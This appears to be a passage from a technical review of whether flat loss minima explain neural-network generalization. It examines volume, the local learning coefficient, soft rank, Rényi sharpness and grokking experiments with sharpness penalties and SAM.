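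As the training set grew, the longest random distance shrank roughly as a power of its size. The exponent was −0.18 for the fully connected MNIST network, so with 1,000 times as much data the distance fell to about 28% of its original value. In a network with 10,000 weights, that would divide the estimated volume by about $10^{5{,}500}$. Architectures that did better with a given amount of data tended to have exponents closer to zero. When the researchers kept the data set fixed and used SAM or changed the batch size, larger volumes were associated with better test accuracy. Volume may therefore help compare solutions to one training problem without explaining why more data improve generalization.

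### Minima that are not bowls

The formula for the volume of a bowl fails if the curvature in any direction is zero, because the volume becomes infinite, and real networks have many such directions. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, shows that the number of nonzero curvatures is at most a constant times the number of neurons times the number of classes. This bound is often a small fraction of the number of weights.

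Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, deals with minima of this kind. It asks how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ falls. Under fairly general conditions,

$$\mathrm{vol}(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{\nu}$$

for small $\varepsilon$, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\nu$ is the local learning coefficient. For a bowl that curves in all $d$ directions, each width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\nu = d/2$. For the one-weight loss $L = w^4$, the width is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\nu$ is 1/4, although the curvature at the minimum is zero and both the trace and the top eigenvalue would call it perfectly flat.

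The coefficient matters because smaller differences in loss become distinguishable as the data set grows. With $m$ examples, differences well below $1/m$ hardly affect a Bayesian posterior, so the relevant tolerance is about $1/m$ and the volume is about $C\,m^{-\nu}$. Specifying the region therefore takes about $\nu\ln m$ nats, so a solution with a lower coefficient is simpler.

A minimum with a lower coefficient can still have a smaller volume at a given tolerance. For example, the loss $w^2$ has a coefficient of 1/2, and the loss $10{,}000\,w^4$ has a coefficient of 1/4. The first minimum is about three times wider at a tolerance of 0.01, but the second is about 32 times wider at a tolerance of $10^{-10}$. The coefficient describes the limit as the tolerance approaches zero, whereas a real network has a fixed amount of data.

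Scherlis and Belrose found that their local volumes shrank in proportion to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, as expected for a bowl that curves in every direction. Other researchers' direct estimates of the local learning coefficient are always lower than $d/2$. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from measuring changes in outputs instead of training loss, or from the initialization distribution, which limits how much flat directions contribute. Their use of random directions may also explain it, because almost every random direction has some curvature. The distance to the edge is then proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the estimated volume to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, even if most of the principal directions are completely flat. The measured exponent is therefore weak evidence that these minima curve in every direction.

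### Counting the directions that the data determine

Another approach treats flat directions as nearly free and asks how many others there are. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose the soft rank of the Hessian,

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of weight decay. A direction with a curvature far above $\rho$ counts as nearly 1, however steep it is, and one far below $\rho$ counts as nearly 0. If every curvature is far below $\rho$, the soft rank is approximately the trace divided by $\rho$.

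Classical statistics offers a reason why steepness might not matter. Suppose the model is calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Then, in a direction with curvature $\lambda_i$, random variation in the $m$ training examples gives the fitted weight a variance of about $1/(m\lambda_i)$ around its ideal value. This raises the loss on new data by half the curvature times that variance, or $1/(2m)$, and the fit lowers the training loss by the same amount. Each direction therefore adds $1/m$ to the expected gap between the two losses. Curvature cancels because a given error in the weight raises the loss more in a steep direction, but the errors there are smaller. Weight decay reduces each direction's contribution to $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\rho)$ times $1/m$, so the total gap is about the soft rank divided by $m$.

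The result requires further technical conditions and holds for a fixed network in the limit of many examples. Deep networks, however, often have more weights than examples. Without calibration, the gap also depends on the ratio of the model's error to its uncertainty. Shoham and colleagues show that this ratio approaches zero on an overfitted network's training data, although it can grow very large on new data. They acknowledge that the soft rank becomes less reliable as overfitting increases.

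Rescaling changes the soft rank much less than the trace. With $\rho = 0.01$, moving the two-weight network from $(1, 1)$ to $(10,\ 0.1)$ raises its soft rank from 0.995 to 0.9999 and its trace from 2 to 100.

In the experiments, Shoham and colleagues trained three small architectures on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. They used 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 training examples and varied the weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They approximated the Hessian by the Fisher matrix on the training data and reported one rank correlation with the generalization gap for each measure:

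| Measure | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Regularized log-determinant | 0.82 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.08 |

The regularized log-determinant, $\tfrac12\sum_i\ln(1+\lambda_i/\rho)$, measures how much the training data shrink the volume of the region that weight decay alone would allow. Its high correlation supports volume over the trace, which in turn does better than the top eigenvalue.

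However, the comparison gives the two best measures an advantage. Weight decay varies between the networks, and $\rho$ appears in the formulas for the soft rank and the log-determinant but not in those for the trace and the top eigenvalue. For the uneven minimum described earlier, the soft rank is 909 at $\rho = 0.001$ and 501 at $\rho = 0.01$, with the same Hessian. If stronger weight decay also reduces the gap, part of the correlation may come from $\rho$ rather than the Hessian. The pool also mixes data sets, architectures and training-set sizes, so a measure can score well by separating CIFAR-10 networks from those trained on MNIST, which is easier. Correlations within groups that share all these settings, like the controlled correlations of Jiang and colleagues, would show how much of the two measures' lead comes from the Hessian.

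### Rényi sharpness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that generalization depends on how uneven the curvatures are. They divide each curvature in a layer by the trace, so that the results $p_i$ add up to 1 like probabilities, and define

$$\text{Rényi sharpness} = \frac{1}{q-1}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\,q},$$

where the order $q$ is a positive number other than 1. This is the negative of the Rényi entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probabilities are spread. If we reverse its sign and take the exponential, we get an effective number of directions. With $q = 0.5$, this number is 1,000 for the even minimum and about 10 for the uneven one.

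| Measure | Even minimum | Uneven minimum | Flatter minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 1,000 | 2,010 | Even |
| Top eigenvalue | 1 | 2,000 | Even |
| Volume, relative to the even minimum | 1 | $10^{997}$ | Uneven |
| Soft rank, $\rho = 0.01$ | 990 | 501 | Uneven |
| Rényi sharpness, $q = 0.5$ | −6.9 | −2.3 | Even |

Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all its curvatures by the same factor, which doesn't change Rényi sharpness. The measure therefore doesn't depend on width. A layer with every curvature equal to 1 has the same Rényi sharpness as a layer with every curvature equal to a million. Rényi sharpness measures the shape of a minimum, so even a perfect correlation with generalization would not show that wide minima generalize better.

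Zhang, Sun and Liu also give PAC-Bayes bounds that rise with Rényi sharpness, but these don't show that an even spectrum is better. They start from a bound that depends on the log-determinant, and therefore on the volume. They split the log-determinant into a part that depends on the trace, which they treat as a constant, and the sum of $\ln p_i$, which they replace with the larger Rényi sharpness. With two curvatures of 1, the sum is −1.39 and the Rényi sharpness of order 2 is −0.69. With curvatures of 1.9 and 0.1, the sum falls to −3.05, which improves the original bound, but the Rényi sharpness rises to −0.10, so the replacement reverses which minimum has the better guarantee.

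The case for Rényi sharpness is therefore mainly empirical. Zhang, Sun and Liu trained ResNets and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimizer. They report that Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the trace, the weight norm, SAM's sharpness and adaptive sharpness did. It also did well on the 56 vision transformers and 72 CLIP models for which Andriushchenko and colleagues had found little correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error. But test error can rank networks differently from the generalization gap.

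For each comparison, they chose the order $q$ that gave the highest correlation, from about 30 candidates. They also tuned the radius of SAM's sharpness and adaptive sharpness this way, with 13 candidates, but the trace has nothing to tune. Their rule for choosing $q$ from the shape of the spectrum agreed with the best choice in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, and orders of 0.5 and 1.5 worked consistently well. This makes tuning less likely to explain the whole result. Choosing the order on some networks and testing it on others would show whether it does.

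Training for low Rényi sharpness gave small gains over SAM on most tasks. Test accuracy was 83.67% against 83.55% with SAM for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, and 63.33% against 60.70% for a ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet. These results hardly test the measure, because Zhang, Sun and Liu replaced the Hessian with squared entries of the gradient to save computation. The resulting method perturbs the weights along the gradient, as SAM does, and differs from SAM mainly in step length.

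In their results, the plain log-determinant of the Hessian correlated negatively with the gap on all six tasks, from −0.20 to −0.61, so networks with larger volumes by this formula tended to have larger gaps. This appears to contradict both the volume hypothesis and the strong results for the regularized log-determinant. But the plain version has no weight-decay term to limit the effect of near-zero curvatures. A curvature of $10^{-12}$ contributes −27.6 to it and one of $10^{-6}$ only −13.8, so curvature differences too small to affect the loss can determine how the networks rank.

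Confidence may also contribute, because confident networks look flatter under the cross-entropy loss. Granziol found that weight decay led to sharper minima and better generalization in several kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Zhang, Sun and Liu varied weight decay and measured the generalization gap as a difference in loss, so an overconfident network with weak weight decay could have both a large apparent volume and a large gap.

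## Tests in networks that generalize long after they memorize

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. This delay lets researchers test the role of flatness by checking whether curvature falls before, during or after the improvement on new data. In the experiments so far, average curvature falls as generalization begins. But networks can become very flat, by both a trace-based measure and the top eigenvalue, and never generalize.

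### Curvature during grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. One table was for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The network trained on half the entries and was tested on the rest. It got nearly all the training entries right within 1,000 steps, but it barely generalized before 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to get the held-out entries right.

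For most of such a run, the training error stays near zero while the test error falls from almost 100% to almost zero. The architecture and the training set don't change, so every checkpoint lies on the same loss surface, which avoids a common objection to comparing networks trained on different data or labels. The size of the weights and the network's confidence still change.

Early evidence gave some support to both kinds of sharpness. Power and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to the weights during training helped, which they considered consistent with noise leading to flatter minima. In one of their tasks, Keskar's worst-case sharpness had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with validation accuracy (accuracy on held-out data). But weight decay helped far more than noise did, more than halving the data needed compared with most other changes to training.

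Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) measured average curvature most directly, in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated the trace of the whole network's Hessian throughout training. The trace peaked before generalization, fell as validation accuracy rose, and started to rise again once training and validation accuracy had both levelled off. The local learning coefficient kept falling until it reached a plateau.

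The fall in the trace is more convincing because their loss was squared error. With cross-entropy, a network can lower its curvature simply by becoming more confident. But weight decay was on throughout training, so a change in the weight norm could explain both the fall and the generalization. The trace later rose while the network kept generalizing, so sharpness at the end of training may differ from sharpness when the network first generalizes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found that longer training on modular arithmetic greatly improved test accuracy even as the volume of the minimum shrank.

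### Training networks to be sharp

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, argue that generalization depends on relative flatness, a trace-based measure from Petzka and colleagues that is high when the minimum is sharp. In a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition, the measure stayed high during memorization and fell steeply around the time the network began to generalize. Features had already begun to cluster by class, another suggested cause of generalization, during memorization.

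To test for causation, they trained networks with an extra term in the loss that rewarded a high value of the measure, and later removed the term. They did this on image and language tasks, not on arithmetic. These are the approximate validation accuracies:

| Network and data | Standard training | With the penalty on flatness | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 78% |
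| Small vision transformer, 100 ImageNet classes | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| TinyBERT, sentiment of sentences | 44% | 38% | 44% |
| DistilGPT2, sentiment of sentences | 45% | 37% | 45% |

All the networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy with the penalty in place. Han and colleagues removed it after 200 passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 150 for the other tasks, and validation accuracy then recovered. They therefore chose the length of the delay. With the penalty on throughout, the CIFAR-10 network's validation accuracy stayed at about 60%, which is poor but far above the 10% expected from guessing.

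The recovery is hard to attribute to flatness because other settings changed at the same time. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, added a schedule to lower it again, and switched on weight decay. Weight decay alone can trigger generalization in grokking. A network that kept the penalty but got the same new settings would have been a useful control.

A penalty of a tenth the usual strength also produced a counterexample to the claim in the paper's title. On CIFAR-10, relative flatness stayed high, yet validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%.

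### What the penalty changes

Han and colleagues did not compute relative flatness itself. They used an upper bound on it for the last layer,

$$\|W\|^2 \cdot \overline{\Big(1-\sum_c p_c^2\Big)\,\|\phi\|^2},$$

where $W$ holds the last layer's weights, $\phi$ is the vector of features entering that layer, $p_c$ is the probability given to class $c$, and the bar denotes an average over the training examples. The averaged part is the trace of the last layer's Hessian. The bound is thus a squared norm times a trace, the same product that appeared in the PAC-Bayes argument, but for one layer. Even a perfect result with it would support the 2017 combination of sharpness and norm, not average width alone.

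The penalty pushed the bound almost to its maximum. For stability, Han and colleagues fixed the length of $\phi$ at 1 and capped the length of $W$ at 50 for CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the term in parentheses is at most 0.9, when every class has the same probability, so the bound cannot exceed $50^2 \times 0.9 = 2{,}250$. Just before they removed the penalty, the bound was 2,210. For the vision transformer, with 100 classes and the length of $W$ capped at 150, the maximum is 22,275 and the measured value was 22,213.

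So the penalty drove both networks almost to the highest value possible, which requires weights at the cap and nearly equal probabilities for all classes. The networks classified the training images correctly but with little confidence, though their actual predictions may have been more confident because Han and colleagues soften the probabilities when computing the penalty. The loss of accuracy may come from the large weights and low confidence together rather than from the shape of the minimum.

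Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, objects that the measure can change when only the network's confidence changes. In the two-class model from earlier, doubling the weight from 5 to 10 makes both the bound and the adaptive trace about 37 times smaller. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, trace the link between the measure and confidence to work on adversarial robustness that predates this dispute, though they accept the conclusion of Han and colleagues.

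Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a different weakness in the bound, which can change even when the classifier's probabilities stay the same. These probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change them. For example, with two classes, one feature, and last-layer weights of 1 and −1, the squared norm is 2. Adding 10 to both weights gives 11 and 9, with a squared norm of 202, so the bound becomes 101 times larger. Exact relative flatness does not change. Subtracting the average of the class weights before computing the norm fixes the problem.

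This weakness hardly affects the measurements in ordinary training. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the shared component inflated the bound by 10% to 12% at the start, and weight decay then removed most of the excess. The weakness matters much more when the bound is part of the loss, because training then rewards the network for growing a component that has no effect on its predictions. Opazo made pairs of networks with identical predictions but a bound 100 times higher in one network than in the other, then trained each network for one step with the bound as a penalty. Afterward, the predictions differed in all 45 pairs. In the five pairs of fully trained ResNets, some class probabilities differed by 0.99 or more. With the repaired bound, the paired networks' predictions still matched after the step.

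In another test, Opazo kept the reported bound about 100 times higher in one network of each pair throughout training, using only the shared component and no penalty. In all five pairs, both networks began to generalize at the same step, so a high value of this bound does not by itself prevent or delay generalization.

Opazo also repeated the longer intervention. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after Opazo removed the penalty and changed the optimizer at the same time. This confirms that the penalty does reversible harm. It is weaker evidence of a delay like that in grokking, where a network first memorizes and then generalizes, because no run both memorized the training set and lost ten points of test accuracy. Three of the five runs only memorized, and the other two only lost the accuracy.

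Opazo had set a delay of 3,000 steps as the criterion, and none of the modular addition runs that generalized were that late. Three runs with the penalty had still not generalized after 100,000 steps, so a long delay remains possible. Opazo concludes that these experiments do not settle whether exact relative flatness is necessary.

### Flat networks that do not generalize

Harwani tried the opposite intervention, using SAM to make networks flatter. The networks were transformers with one or two layers that learned addition modulo 97 or 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. Of 180 runs with SAM and no weight decay, none reached 99% validation accuracy. Of 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% did. These are averages at the end of training for one-layer networks on addition modulo 113:

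| Training | Validation accuracy | Top eigenvalue | Bound on relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31% | 0.0021 | 48 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| SAM, radius 0.5 | 42% | 0.00003 | 0.28 |
| SAM, radius 0.5, and weight decay | 100% | 1.3 | 1,560 |

The networks trained with SAM alone were by far the flattest on both measures, and the ones trained with SAM and weight decay were the sharpest. Low sharpness was therefore not enough for generalization. (The networks without weight decay did learn something, since guessing would give less than 1%.)

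Harwani's own objection also applies to these results, because the loss was cross-entropy, which makes confident networks look flat by the top eigenvalue too. Without weight decay, little stops a network from growing more confident about its training examples, so the extremely low values in the third row may partly reflect confidence. Harwani also reports the top eigenvalue divided by the squared norm of the weights. This does not correct for scale, because larger weights often mean lower curvature, and the division makes networks with large weights look flatter still.

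What Harwani calls an algorithmic separation is a theorem about why SAM fails alone but helps with weight decay. It builds on the string task of Wen and colleagues, where a memorizing network and one that has learned the rule can have the same trace but different norms. For strings of length $d$, if the hidden units of both networks have the same scale $s$, that trace is

$$s^2 + \frac{d+1}{s^2}.$$

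The generalizing network has the smaller norm once there are enough examples, so weight decay can favour it.

The theorem's other part concerns stability. The memorizing network's nonzero eigenvalues all have the same size $\lambda$. By the limit explained earlier, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ can stay at this solution if $\eta\lambda < 2$. In Harwani's approximation, SAM can stay only if

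$$\eta\lambda(1+\gamma\lambda) < 2,$$

where $\gamma$ grows with SAM's radius. If $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.1, the limits on $\lambda$ are 20 and 10. Weight decay shrinks the scale $s$, and when $s$ is small, shrinking it further raises the curvature. Once $\lambda$ passes 10, SAM pushes the weights out of the memorizing solution, while gradient descent would remain there until $\lambda$ reached 20.

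This explains how SAM could leave the memorizing network sooner, but not why it would settle at the generalizing one. As in the earlier comparison of two such networks, the generalizing network's top eigenvalue is at least as high as the memorizing network's at the same scale, so SAM would push the weights out of the generalizing solution too.

In these experiments, SAM did speed up grokking when weight decay was on. For one-layer networks on addition modulo 97, the average time to generalize fell from 11,169 passes through the data to 2,798. Because SAM needs two gradients per step, this roughly fourfold speedup is only about twofold in computation. In two-layer networks the best speedup was about twofold, which the extra gradients cancel out.

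### Average or worst case

Part of the disagreement concerns causation. Han and colleagues claim that flatness is necessary, while SAM alone tests whether it is sufficient. A flat network that doesn't generalize therefore doesn't contradict Han's claim. The networks in Harwani's last row, which are sharp but generalize, are better evidence against it, but Harwani measured them at the end of training. Cullen and colleagues found that the trace rises again by then, so those networks could have been flatter when they began to generalize.

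The choice of measure explains another part. In the one-layer networks, weight decay lowered the bound on relative flatness from 48 to 9.2 but raised the top eigenvalue from 0.0021 to 0.055. The networks that generalize therefore look flatter by the first measure and sharper by the second. The same reversal occurred for addition modulo 97, although runs varied so much that the averages are uncertain. Two-layer networks trained with weight decay were sharper by both measures.

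This reversal does not show that average-case sharpness is the better measure. The bound covers only the last layer and includes its norm, while the top eigenvalue covers the whole network without the norm, so the two differ in more than averaging. Harwani also did not measure the trace of the whole network. All the runs used SAM on the full training set at once, which in theory lowers the top eigenvalue but not the trace. The failure of SAM alone is therefore mainly evidence that worst-case flatness is not enough to cause generalization. The bound was also low in the same networks, which makes a low trace look doubtful as a cause too, but the networks' confidence could explain the bound's low values.

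### What a matched experiment would hold fixed

A better test would start several copies of one memorizing network from the same checkpoint and train them on the same arithmetic task, with the same optimizer, learning rate and order of examples. One copy would get a penalty on the trace of the whole Hessian, and another a penalty on its top eigenvalue. Each penalty would need a compensating term to hold the other measure steady. A control copy would get perturbations of similar strength that change neither measure. Training on squared error would keep a network from appearing flatter just because its predictions became more confident.

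Holding the norm constant might prevent grokking, so in every copy the norm should fall as it did in an ordinary run that generalized. If the copy with the falling trace then generalized well before the control, and the copy with the falling top eigenvalue did not, average width would have a causal role that the norm could not explain. To test whether a fall in the trace is necessary, one more copy should keep its trace at the memorizing level while its norm falls. If that copy generalized on time, the fall in the trace would not be necessary.
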